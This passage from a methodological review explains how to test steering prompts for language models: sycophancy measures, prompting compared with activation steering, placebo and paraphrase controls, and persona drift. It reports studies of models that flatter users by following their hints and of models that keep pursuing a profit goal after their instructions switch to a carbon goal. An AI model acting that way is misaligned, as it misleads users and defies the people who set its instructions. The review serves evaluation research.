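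The scoring may also favour rewriting. Each reply opens by quoting either a claim or a question, so the judges could often tell which arm it came from, and a quoted question contains less of an opinion to agree with. At least half of all replies scored 0 or 1 out of 15, so the differences are mostly between mild cases.

### When a plain request backfires

The plain request worked fairly well for Dubois and colleagues. It worked much less well in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), which used different models and a different measure.

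Their measure needs no judge model. They put a question to a model twice, once with a hint that the answer is yes and once with a hint that it is no, and neither hint contains any evidence. If the answer depends on the hint, the model is following the user. For yes-or-no questions the score is

S = log₁₀ { [P(yes | hint of yes) + τ] / [P(yes | hint of no) + τ] },

where each P is the share of questions the model answers with yes, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A model that says yes to 60% of questions after a hint of yes and 30% after a hint of no scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the hints made no difference overall, and a negative score means that the model tended to go against them.

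Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three sets: debate questions, pairs of answers to compare, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The hints varied in certainty and grammar, from "It might be the case" to "Consider that it is certainly the case". Scores were mostly positive and tended to be higher with more certain hints. Hints phrased as questions usually had the least effect, which agrees with Dubois and colleagues' first experiment.

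Very high scores need careful interpretation. With 500 items, a score can exceed about 2.7 only if the lower share is exactly zero, and then τ determines the size of the number. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 on one kind of hint in the answer-comparison set because it chose answer A about 93% of the time after a hint towards it and never after a hint away from it. This is extreme, but the score would have been 3.97 with a τ of one ten-thousandth.

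They then tried two remedies on the debate questions. The plain instruction told the model not to be sycophantic, not to let the user's premise influence its answer, and to reply with a single word. The elaborate method kept the first two requests and added ten worked examples with five reasoning steps each, including what the answer would be if the user had hinted the opposite.

The plain instruction was unreliable. It raised sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout and only partly reduced it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which was also when sycophancy was generally strongest. The study is inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.6, since the results describe a partial reduction but the discussion describes an over-correction into disagreeing with the user.

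The elaborate method brought most scores close to zero. The table gives scores for the most certain hints, and its first column averages the four kinds of hint in the study's full results.

| Model | No added instruction | Examples and reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
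| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Bhalla and Gligorić report a starting score of 1.40 for Opus, but that is close to its score for imperative hints alone. Averages can also hide opposing effects. Sonnet's 0.46 combines 1.47 for imperatives with −0.53 for statements ending in a tag such as "isn't it?".

These results support the claim that a plain instruction is not a dependable safeguard when the model has to answer in one word. They don't show that imagining the opposite hint makes the elaborate method work, because that method also included ten examples and let the model reason. A fair control would let the model reason with the plain instruction too, or pair the instruction with ten examples of ordinary reasoning.

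The examples give some reason for doubt. In all ten, the answer at the first step contradicts the user's hint, which might by itself push a model towards disagreement. In the five examples where the user hints that a claim is false, the first step wrongly describes the hint as suggesting that the claim is true. If the method works despite that mistake, the logic of the steps may matter less than having steps at all.

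Different measures may explain part of the disagreement with *Ask Don't Tell*. A request not to be sycophantic can easily make 150 words of advice less flattering without changing the model's one-word verdict. The studies also tested different models, and Bhalla and Gligorić's results by model show that a pooled average could hide large differences between models.

A lower sycophancy score is not always an improvement, whichever prompt produces it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models changed an answer after the user suggested another, and after a reliable source such as a textbook did. In half of the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Simple system prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the reliable source as well as the user. Across four frontier models,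 the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

A comparison therefore needs to test, for both methods, whether the model still responds to good reasons. Bhalla and Gligorić ran such a test for their elaborate method, on Claude Sonnet. After hints towards yes, the model answered yes to about 42% of questions without evidence, 57% to 59% with supporting evidence and 28% to 32% with opposing evidence. They describe no such test for the plain instruction, so we can't say which method does less damage.

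### Plain prompting as the method to beat

Research on activation steering uses prompting as the simple baseline for more elaborate methods that work inside the model. Most of these methods add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations as it generates text. The vectors often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into thousands of features, which researchers then label with concepts.

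In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods do better than prompting. They took 500 concepts from a public list of such features and tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each one into answers to unrelated instructions. For the prompting arm, they had another language model write a prompt for each concept and placed it before the instruction. These prompts were more elaborate than a plain request, but nobody tuned them on the results.

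A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, relevant reply that ignores the concept scores 0, and so does one that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" without answering. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. This suits a steering test, because pushing harder on the activations tends to add more of the concept at the expense of the answer.

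Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength properly. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, picked the strength that scored best on five of them, and reported its score on the other five.

Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2. The best method that retrained part of the model averaged 0.741, and Wu and colleagues' own new activation method, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. Vectors from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165, and prompting beat them in 94.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, where prompting scored about 1.07.

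Both models date from 2024. Many of the 500 labels describe particular words rather than broad ideas, so the result covers a narrow kind of control. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, comparing a plain instruction with up to six internal methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives percentages for the three models in that order, and the last column shows the result of the best internal method for each model and task.

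| Task | No steering | Plain instruction | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a format rule | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 34.0 |
| Decide correctly about a tool, then use it | 13.0 / 2.0 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 20.8 / 45.3 | 18.3 / 4.0 / 26.5 |
| Complete a longer task with tools | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.5 / 7.0 / 1.2 |
| Solve mathematics problems | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 |
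| Recognise unsafe actions | 37.2 / 34.7 / 33.8 | 46.9 / 51.1 / 48.9 | 48.3 / 46.1 / 51.1 |

Prompting wins easily when a sentence can state the behaviour exactly. One format rule was to end the reply with "Hope this helps!", and no internal method did this even once. Prompting won on format by more than 50 points, even though the comparison favoured the internal methods. For each internal method, but not for the prompt, Cai and colleagues chose the best setting on the same 200 questions they used for the final score. Most methods had 15 settings to choose from, so luck could have added several points to their scores.

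An instruction does less for behaviour that depends on ability. On the mathematics problems it lowered accuracy in two of the three models, and the best internal method gained at most about three points over no steering. Internal steering also has only a small advantage on longer tool tasks, with seven successes against six in 600 conversations on Gemma. Taking the best of several internal methods in each cell also inflates the internal results, so these rows don't establish that internal steering is better.

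The more serious challenge to prompting comes from a method trained to imitate it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same text with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas most activation methods apply the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a small add-on to reproduce the prompt's effect, with a strength that varies from token to token.

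The strongest version beat the published prompting scores on two of the *AXBENCH* test sets, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. It gained by expressing the concept more strongly, but the 2B model's answers also became noticeably less relevant. On a test of format instructions, the best imitating version for each model beat the prompt by one or two points on two models and lost by 3.5 and 13.8 points on the other two. Part of the loss comes from instructions that contain a number, such as a request for two sections, which a single steering direction can't express. Without those instructions, one version beat prompting on three of the four models.

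Prompting therefore no longer has the best score on *AXBENCH*, but the comparison was uneven. The add-on learned from 72 examples per concept, written by a stronger language model, while the prompting score came from one untuned prompt. A fair comparison would use the same examples to search for better prompts. The two approaches can also work together. On the format test, using one version of the add-on with the prompt raised accuracy on all four models, in one case from 72.5% to 89.8%, but made the replies slightly less coherent.

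### Were the plain prompts written to lose?

Researchers usually write both the method they hope to publish and the plain request they compare it with. Without being dishonest, they may spend months on the method and only a minute on the plain request. A sceptic can fairly say that when an elaborate prompt is reported to beat a plain one, the plain one was often a single careless sentence.

An unequal comparison is a problem when the arm with the advantage wins. If that arm loses, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

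| Comparison | Extra advantage | Arm that had it | Arm that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, one-step rewriting | Idea came from results on the same pool of questions | Rewriting | Rewriting |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | Ten examples and room to reason | Elaborate prompt | Elaborate prompt |
| Wu and colleagues | Strength chosen for each concept | Internal methods | Prompt |
| Cai and colleagues, format rules | Best setting chosen on the test questions | Internal methods | Prompt |
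| Heyman and Vandeputte, *AXBENCH* sets | 72 training examples per concept | Internal add-on | Internal add-on |

The results in favour of prompting are therefore the most secure. Wu and colleagues also had reason to hope for the opposite result, since prompting beat their own new method. Dubois and colleagues' advantage is slight. The gap between questions and claims in their first experiment was far too large for selection to explain, and the two prompts they compared differ by only a few words. The objection matters most for Bhalla and Gligorić's comparison.

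Readers need the exact text of the plain request to judge whether an elaborate prompt beat it in a fair comparison. They also need to know how many wordings of each prompt the researchers tried, whether they chose between them on separate tasks, and whether both prompts had the same examples, model calls and room to reason. The paper should report results for each model separately, because the same sentence can help one model and hurt another.

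A doubtful control also takes little work to repair. Anyone with access to the model and the test questions can write five plain sentences and run them. The tutoring company could choose the best of the five on one set of problems, then test it against the 2,000-token prompt on another. If the sentence scores within a preset margin of the long prompt, the company has little reason to keep paying for the other 1,980 tokens at every turn just to make the tutor hold back answers. The tutor's name and patient manner would each need a separate plain request and score.

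## Is it the content of the prompt that works, or would any added text do?

A 2,000-token role prompt can outperform a one-sentence request for reasons unrelated to its rules. The prompt also adds headings, bullet points and a particular choice of words, and it puts 2,000 tokens before the student's first message. Any of these could change how the tutor replies. To claim that its rules about hints make the difference, the company has to separate the effect of their content from the effects of the prompt's wording, length, position and format.

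Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms from causal inference. A researcher who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis can change the gender only by editing the text, perhaps by replacing "he" with "she" or adding the word "female", and each edit also changes the grammar and the tokens. The result measures the effect of gender only if every way of writing the change would have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. When this assumption fails, the edit is a compound treatment, a mixture of the variable of interest and the words that express it.

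In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) trained models on small sets of examples with sensible, irrelevant or misleading instructions. The models learned about as fast with many of the irrelevant instructions as with sensible ones. They were far worse at following instructions than current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

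### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to test whether an edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size would. The method has four steps:

1. Make the edit of interest, such as swapping every gendered word, and record the share of the prompt's tokens that it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point.
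3. Run the model under test on all three versions, and measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each move its output away from the output for the original.
4. Test whether the edit moved the output further than the paraphrase did.

The second step matters because larger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. An edit will therefore look too weak beside a much heavier paraphrase and too strong beside a much lighter one.

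The simplest measure for the third step is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It misses any change in the model's confidence that leaves the answer the same. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the possible answers. If P holds the probabilities for the original prompt, Q those for the edited prompt and M the average of the two, then

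JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

and the sum covers every answer option k. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer is still yes, so the edit doesn't count toward the flip rate, but the divergence is 0.021. A fall from 55% to 45% flips the answer, although the divergence is only 0.007.

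For the fourth step, Yang and colleagues calculate a difference for each prompt i:

Δᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased).

They then use a paired t-test to see whether the average Δ is greater than zero. Pairing the two changes by prompt reduces noise, as pairing by question does when two arms share the same questions.

Calculating the divergence requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not release. The measure also works better for questions with a few fixed answers than for long replies. The tutoring company would have to apply the same logic to its scores.

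### Results with a matched paraphrase

The 14.9% and 14.1% flip rates for the medical exam questions came from the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers overall, but it changed more after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%, p = 0.038). The larger model therefore showed some sensitivity to gender, though much less than the 7.4% would suggest without the control.

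Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, a set of medical cases that earlier researchers had used to argue that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. They tested two Llama models on 100 cases, with three yes-or-no questions about what the patient should do. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. They compared each edit with a matched paraphrase on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

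A second control put one irrelevant sentence before the case: "A family member came with me to the appointment." The table shows how much higher the flip rate was for each style edit than for each control on the question of managing at home.

| Edit | Model | Above the fixed sentence | Above the matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Llama-3.1-8B | 26 points | 17 points |
| Colourful language | Llama-3.1-70B | 10 points | 2 points |
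| Uncertain language | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 points | 0 points |
| Uncertain language | Llama-3.1-70B | 8 points | 0 points |

The style edits changed far more tokens than the fixed sentence added, so much of their apparent effect probably came from the size of the edit. Comparing them with sampling noise would not have controlled for size. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of the paraphrase.

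The 120 tests could easily have missed a modest effect of gender on the models, because they are five measures of the same 24 comparisons, each with only 100 cases, and the correction set a strict threshold of about 0.004. Yang and colleagues did check that the method can detect a very large effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. But this is little evidence that the method would detect an effect of a few points.

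The method also detected a smaller effect where there was good reason to expect one. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, swapped the gender in each and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The models usually favored one profession so strongly that this rarely changed the answer. On the larger model, the share of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the swap than with the paraphrase.

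The direction of a change matters even more for steering prompts, because the developer wants to move behaviour one way. Suppose a paraphrase changes the tutor's behaviour on 14 of 100 problems, improving it on seven and worsening it on seven. A new rule also changes it on 14, but improves it on 12 and worsens it on two. The flip rates are equal, but only the rule raises the average score, by ten points. The company should therefore compare signed changes in its fidelity score, and use flip rates only to see how unstable the individual replies are.

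### Rewording the steering prompt

Yang and colleagues reworded the task. Researchers testing a steering prompt can also reword the prompt and keep the task the same. The tutoring company could write five versions of its role prompt, with the same rules in different sentences, and run each on the same problems.

Suppose the tutor scores 60 with no prompt and 90 with the original one. If the five rewordings score between 87 and 91, the gain depends little on how the rules are worded. If the rewordings average 75, half of the gain depends on the exact wording. If the original was the best of many drafts, its 90 may be inflated, so it should be tested again on the same new problems as its rewordings.

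A paraphrase can also lose part of the original meaning. Yang and colleagues note that even a small change of wording in a medical case can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. If the output changes because the meaning did, the control is too strict and can hide a real effect. For the role prompt, someone who has not seen the scores should check that the paraphrase keeps every rule.

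Alignment evaluations, which test models for traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy, need reworded versions of their questions for the same reason. If every question has only one wording, the score partly reflects that wording. Researchers who report the average size of the change between wordings, ignoring its direction, also need to run the original questions repeatedly, because chance alone makes that average greater than zero.

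The company needs a placebo to test whether length matters, because the five rewordings in its paraphrase control are all about as long as the original.

### When padding did nearly as well as reasoning

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a placebo can change the interpretation of a result. In the study, one model tried to talk another out of its answer. The persuasion rate was the share of cases in which the second model switched to the answer the first was promoting. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, and Zhao and colleagues could choose whether to pass on the reasoning these models wrote.

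Passing the reasoning on to the second model made the persuaders much more successful. To test whether the reasons themselves had persuaded the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text.

| Text added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
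| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The padding, the random tokens and the repeated conclusion were all as long as the reasoning they replaced. Reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points and padding by 16.0, about four fifths as much. Without the padding control, the whole increase from reasoning would have looked like the effect of good arguments.

Unlike the padding, the repeated conclusion keeps part of the relevant content, since it repeats the claim without the reasons. Its score suggests that the reasons were unnecessary for persuasion, but this control can't separate the effect of length from the effect of repeating the claim.

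Content still mattered when the added text was another model's reasoning, which lowered the persuasion rate by 14 points compared with no added text. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning, and another model's reasoning may well conflict with the answer the persuader is promoting. They do not list this text among the substitutes they matched for length, so length may also have contributed.

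The effect of repetition depends on the model. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images on 920 questions about pictures, all of which every model had first answered correctly. They then told each model that a wrong answer was right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 26.4% when the message simply insisted on the wrong answer and to 79.6% when it gave a false argument. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 59.3% after insistence and 10.5% after the argument. A placebo result from one model may therefore not hold for another.

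### When matched text did not do the job

Unrelated text is a poor substitute for a fact the model needs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly when a needed passage was missing, and then supplied the passage. As a control, Du instead added the same number of unrelated passages in the same positions, so that the prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average.

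The real passages corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the unrelated ones did (95% interval 18.1 to 26.7). Du also found that deleting irrelevant passages did 10.1 points better than replacing them with other irrelevant text of the same length. In both cases the content of the passages mattered, not just their length and position.

Du's result is compatible with the persuasion study. A model can't learn from padding where a composer died, but padding may still make a weak argument look more substantial. Steering prompts probably include both kinds of case. A rule the model could not guess, such as ending every reply with a set phrase, has to be in the prompt. But a tutor model is already somewhat patient without being told to be, and irrelevant text could plausibly make it more or less so.

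*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to steering and used a placebo reminder, but it measured a different outcome. It tested whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, a model read 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour in each, then chose a teammate from one of the groups. An unbiased model would choose the smaller group about half the time. Nine models chose it 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for people.

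Mai and colleagues then added a reminder to compare proportions and ignore the totals. This raised the share of answers choosing the smaller group from 17% to 25% in a Llama model, from 11% to 24% in a Gemma model and from 28% to 50% in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Another task asked how likely two ambiguous events were to be connected. In that task, a reminder to weigh the evidence and consider other explanations lowered the ratings by 17% to 26%.

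They also wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length, which asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. In the models' activations, the real reminder had made features linked to analysis more active in the second task and features linked to the details of the story less active. The placeholder had smaller or inconsistent effects.

This comparison covers only activations. Mai and colleagues report the models' choices with and without the real reminder, but not with the placeholder. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the reminder's content improved the choices, although the instruction to compare proportions makes this likely. The activation evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the scores for each feature seem to cover the words of the prompt, including the reminder. If so, a text about weighing evidence would activate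 features for weighing evidence just because its words are in the prompt, and a text about formatting would not. Running the placeholder on the original questions and counting the answers would show whether the reminder's content improved the choices.

### İşcan's two gates

Showing that a prompt's content matters requires comparing the prompt with both no prompt and a placebo. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires an intervention to beat the baseline (the signal gate) and then to beat placebos of the same form (the content gate). If it passes only the signal gate, its effect is attributed to the form of the added text.

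İşcan applied the rule to small language models that write code. When a program fails a test, developers often show the model the error and ask it to try again. İşcan tested whether the facts about the error help, or whether a retry prompt of the same form would work as well without them. The prompt experiment had four arms.

| Arm | What the retry prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Error content | The task and facts about the error, from a system that goes on learning during the test |
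| Baseline | The same, from a version of the system that has stopped learning |
| Content-free placebo | The task and the same layout, with an empty block in place of the facts |
| Mismatched placebo | The task and the same layout, with facts about an error in a different task |

Each arm had four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests. İşcan set the criteria for success before the experiment. The error-content arm had to solve at least three more tasks than the baseline and at least five more than each placebo.

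The model solved 10 tasks with the real facts and 12 with the content-free placebo. The real facts had to beat the placebo by five tasks to pass the content gate, so they failed. A parallel experiment that trained small add-ons to the model's weights had a similar outcome. The model solved 8 tasks after training on real pairs of tasks and errors, the same as with no training, and 10 after training on shuffled pairs.

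İşcan warns that these results are not evidence that the arms are equivalent, because forty tasks are too few. If three tasks had been solved only with the error content and five only with the placebo, the 95% interval for the effect of the error content would run from about 19 percentage points worse to 9 points better, so a useful gain would still be possible.

The gates also differ from significance tests. To test a difference between arms, İşcan used an exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that one arm solved and the other did not. If the content makes no difference, each of those tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either arm. Leads of five tasks to none and eight to three would both pass a gate set at five, but the first has a p-value of 0.03 and the second 0.11. İşcan reports the tests alongside the gates, which is right for such a small sample.

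The study tested only models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Models that small may be unable to use a description of their mistake, but a larger model might benefit from it. The results are also based on visible tests, which a faulty program can pass. İşcan planned to use hidden tests only if the content passed the first stage.

The first version of the content-free placebo mistakenly removed the programming task along with the facts about the error. The model in that arm would have been answering a generic prompt, so any informative text would have beaten the placebo. İşcan found the mistake in a pilot, corrected it and left it in the record. The tutoring company would make the same mistake if its placebo also removed the student's question.

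The tutor also shows why both gates are necessary. Suppose it holds back the answer in 60% of sessions with no prompt, 60% with the role prompt, and 45% with a placebo of 2,000 tokens of rules about museum specimens. The role prompt beats the placebo by 15 points, but only because the placebo made the model worse. The role prompt fails the signal gate because it did not beat the no-prompt baseline.

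### No text is inert

The objection to all placebo prompts is that no text is inert. Unlike a sugar pill, which contains nothing that acts on the disease, every token in the context window can affect what the model writes. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy. Placebo rules about museum specimens could lead a model acting as a tutor to mention museums, and random tokens could make the student's message look like part of a damaged file.

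The objection is correct, and it limits what a single placebo can show. A placebo that harms the model's performance makes the real prompt's content look more effective than it is, while one that improves performance makes it look less effective. Different placebo designs tend to bias the comparison in different directions.

| Placebo | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens or padding | Length and position | May confuse the model, which flatters the real prompt |
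| Unrelated rules in the same layout | Length, position, format and fluent language | May draw the model towards the wrong subject |
| Generic reminder to read carefully and answer clearly | Length, position and the tone of an instruction | May help with the task, which hides part of the real effect |
| The real template with its key content blanked out | Almost everything except the content | May still suggest what the missing content was |
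| Content from a different task | Format and the type of content | May contradict the task and do harm |
| The real prompt with its words shuffled | Length and vocabulary | Words such as "hint" may still steer the model |

A practical test uses several placebos with different weaknesses. If a prompt beats padding, unrelated rules and a generic reminder, its advantage is hard to attribute to length, layout or the mere presence of instructions. If it beats padding but only ties with the generic reminder, any sensible instruction would probably have helped. Comparing the placebos with no prompt also shows which of them help or harm the model by themselves.

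One text of each kind is a small sample. The company could write five sets of unrelated rules, on museums, gardening, shipping and so on, to check whether its result depends on a peculiarity of the museum text. Running a hundred sessions with one set of rules wouldn't test this, because every session would share that set's peculiarities.

Testing a prompt against several placebos doesn't always require a correction for multiple testing. If the company claims that its prompt beats every placebo, each comparison can use the ordinary 5% level, because the claim fails if any comparison fails. The company needs the correction only if it reports success against whichever placebo the prompt beat.

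Suppose the tutor holds back the answer in 90% of sessions with the role prompt and 60% with no prompt. It does so in 58% with the unrelated rules, 66% with a generic reminder and 71% with a role prompt written for a customer-service agent. The tutor's role prompt gains 30 points over no prompt, but the customer-service prompt also gains 11. The company can safely credit its teaching rules with about 19 points, if that gap is much larger than the noise. A test of mid-conversation reminders would need placebo reminders at the same points in the session. Work on persona drift has so far lacked this control.

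## How can one show that a prompt prevents drift?

Showing that added text prevents drift requires comparing how much the behavior declines with the text and without it. The tutoring company could measure each decline by recording how often its tutor holds back the answer in the first ten exchanges of a session and in the last ten.

| Arm | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt alone (control) | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
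| Rewritten role prompt | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Role prompt with reminders | 80% | 72% | −8 points |

The rewritten prompt raises the first score by ten points but loses 20 points over the session, as the control does, so it does not prevent drift. The reminders prevent 12 of the 20 points of loss. If the company looked only at the late scores, 70% and 72%, it would conclude that the two changes have about the same effect.

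### Separating level from slope

Researchers usually test for this difference with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × text + β₂ × time + β₃ × (text × time) + error.

"Text" is 1 in the arm with the added text and 0 in the control, and time starts at 0. β₁ is the difference between the arms' scores at the start, β₂ is the control's slope, and β₃ is the difference between the two slopes. If time runs from 0 to 1 over the tutor's session, β₂ is −20, and β₃ is 0 for the rewritten prompt and +12 for the reminders. The claim that a text prevents drift is a claim about β₃, the condition-by-time interaction. The model also needs terms for each conversation, because scores from the same conversation are correlated.

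Testing each arm separately is not enough to show that a prompt prevents drift, because the control may show a significant decline and the prompted arm a non-significant one even when the two declines are nearly the same size.

Li and colleagues found that a method can improve instruction-following at the start of a conversation without reducing drift. Classifier-free guidance, one of the methods they tested, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of token probabilities. With this method, the model followed its instructions remarkably well in the first round, but the benefit did not carry over into longer conversations. Repeating the system prompt had its greatest advantage in the later rounds, as one would expect from a method that reduces drift.

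Slopes can mislead near the ends of a scale. A control that has already fallen almost to zero can't fall much further, so a prompted arm that is still high may decline faster late in the session. The result can also depend on whether the decline is measured in points or as a proportion of the early score. The control in the table loses 25% of its early score and the rewritten prompt loses 22%, so a company that used proportions could report a small benefit. It should choose between the two measures before it sees the results.

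### What should late behaviour be compared with?

Researchers have to choose whether to measure drift from the model's first behaviour or from its written instructions. If a tutor is told not to give away answers but gives away 30% of them from beginning to end, it has not drifted from its first behaviour, but it has broken its instructions throughout.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly stable when measured against its first behaviour, yet fail completely when measured against its current instructions. In one experiment, models managed a simulated share portfolio for profit for 15 steps. The system prompt was then rewritten to make minimising carbon emissions the goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit.

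It is better to measure drift against the written instructions when they state something that a scorer can check. When they don't, for example when a prompt says that a character is "often" distracted, the model's first behaviour is a useful baseline. A stable score against that baseline shows only consistency, because the model may have played the character badly from the start.

The measurement also has to be comparable between early and late turns. A student's fortieth question may be harder than the first, and a tutor could give away more answers for that reason alone, even if the prompt's influence had not weakened. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues used a fixed probe question. They had two copies of a model talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe, and had the model answer again. If the system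 prompt said to reply in French, the probe might ask what a tourist does in London, and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The probe never became part of the conversation, so it could not affect later rounds.

A probe interrupts the conversation and may show only that the model can still follow the instruction when asked something new. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated students described themselves consistently when questioned directly, while their simulated behaviour faded in open conversation. A thorough test would therefore examine both answers to probes and ordinary replies.

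Finally, the tutor must drift in the control arm. Menon and colleagues pressured seven newer models for 30 steps to abandon the profit goal, and none drifted apart from small fluctuations, so nobody could use that task to show that a reminder prevents drift in those models. The company should therefore use its control to find a kind of session in which the tutor drifts, then run all the arms on new sessions of that kind.

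### 1,200 conversations with a simulated student

Leins and colleagues ran the most direct test of prompts against drift in September 2026. They had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. One version of the persona often had symptoms, and the other sometimes did. Earlier work had found a decline with both versions. Leins and colleagues left out milder personas because those had hardly drifted.

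Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from the student and 14 from the friend. At a checkpoint after every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated those turns on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. The score is the sum of the average ratings, so it ranges from 0 to 54. The judges didn't see the persona prompt, and the added text never appeared in the transcript, so nothing in the transcript directly identified the arm. There were six arms, four models and two personas, with 25 runs of each combination, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

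Two arms added text on a fixed schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. Three others added it only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its value at the first checkpoint. The text was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, a repeat of the whole persona prompt (reinjection), or a new instruction to correct the particular behaviours that had changed. A separate model wrote this instruction in two to four sentences after reading the persona, the latest four turns and a table of the 18 ratings. The student model saw any added text for only one reply.

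The scores fell steeply between the first two checkpoints and more slowly afterwards, so Leins and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at checkpoint 2. They compared the slopes of the second line because no added text could affect a rating before checkpoint 3.

| Arm | First → last average score | Slope after checkpoint 2 | Slower than control by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 27.5 → 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
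| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 26.6 → 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection, triggered | 26.2 → 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, triggered | 26.6 → 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The slopes are in points per checkpoint. For reinjection on a fixed schedule, the reduction is

[−1.56 − (−2.39)] / 2.39 = 0.83 / 2.39 ≈ 35%.

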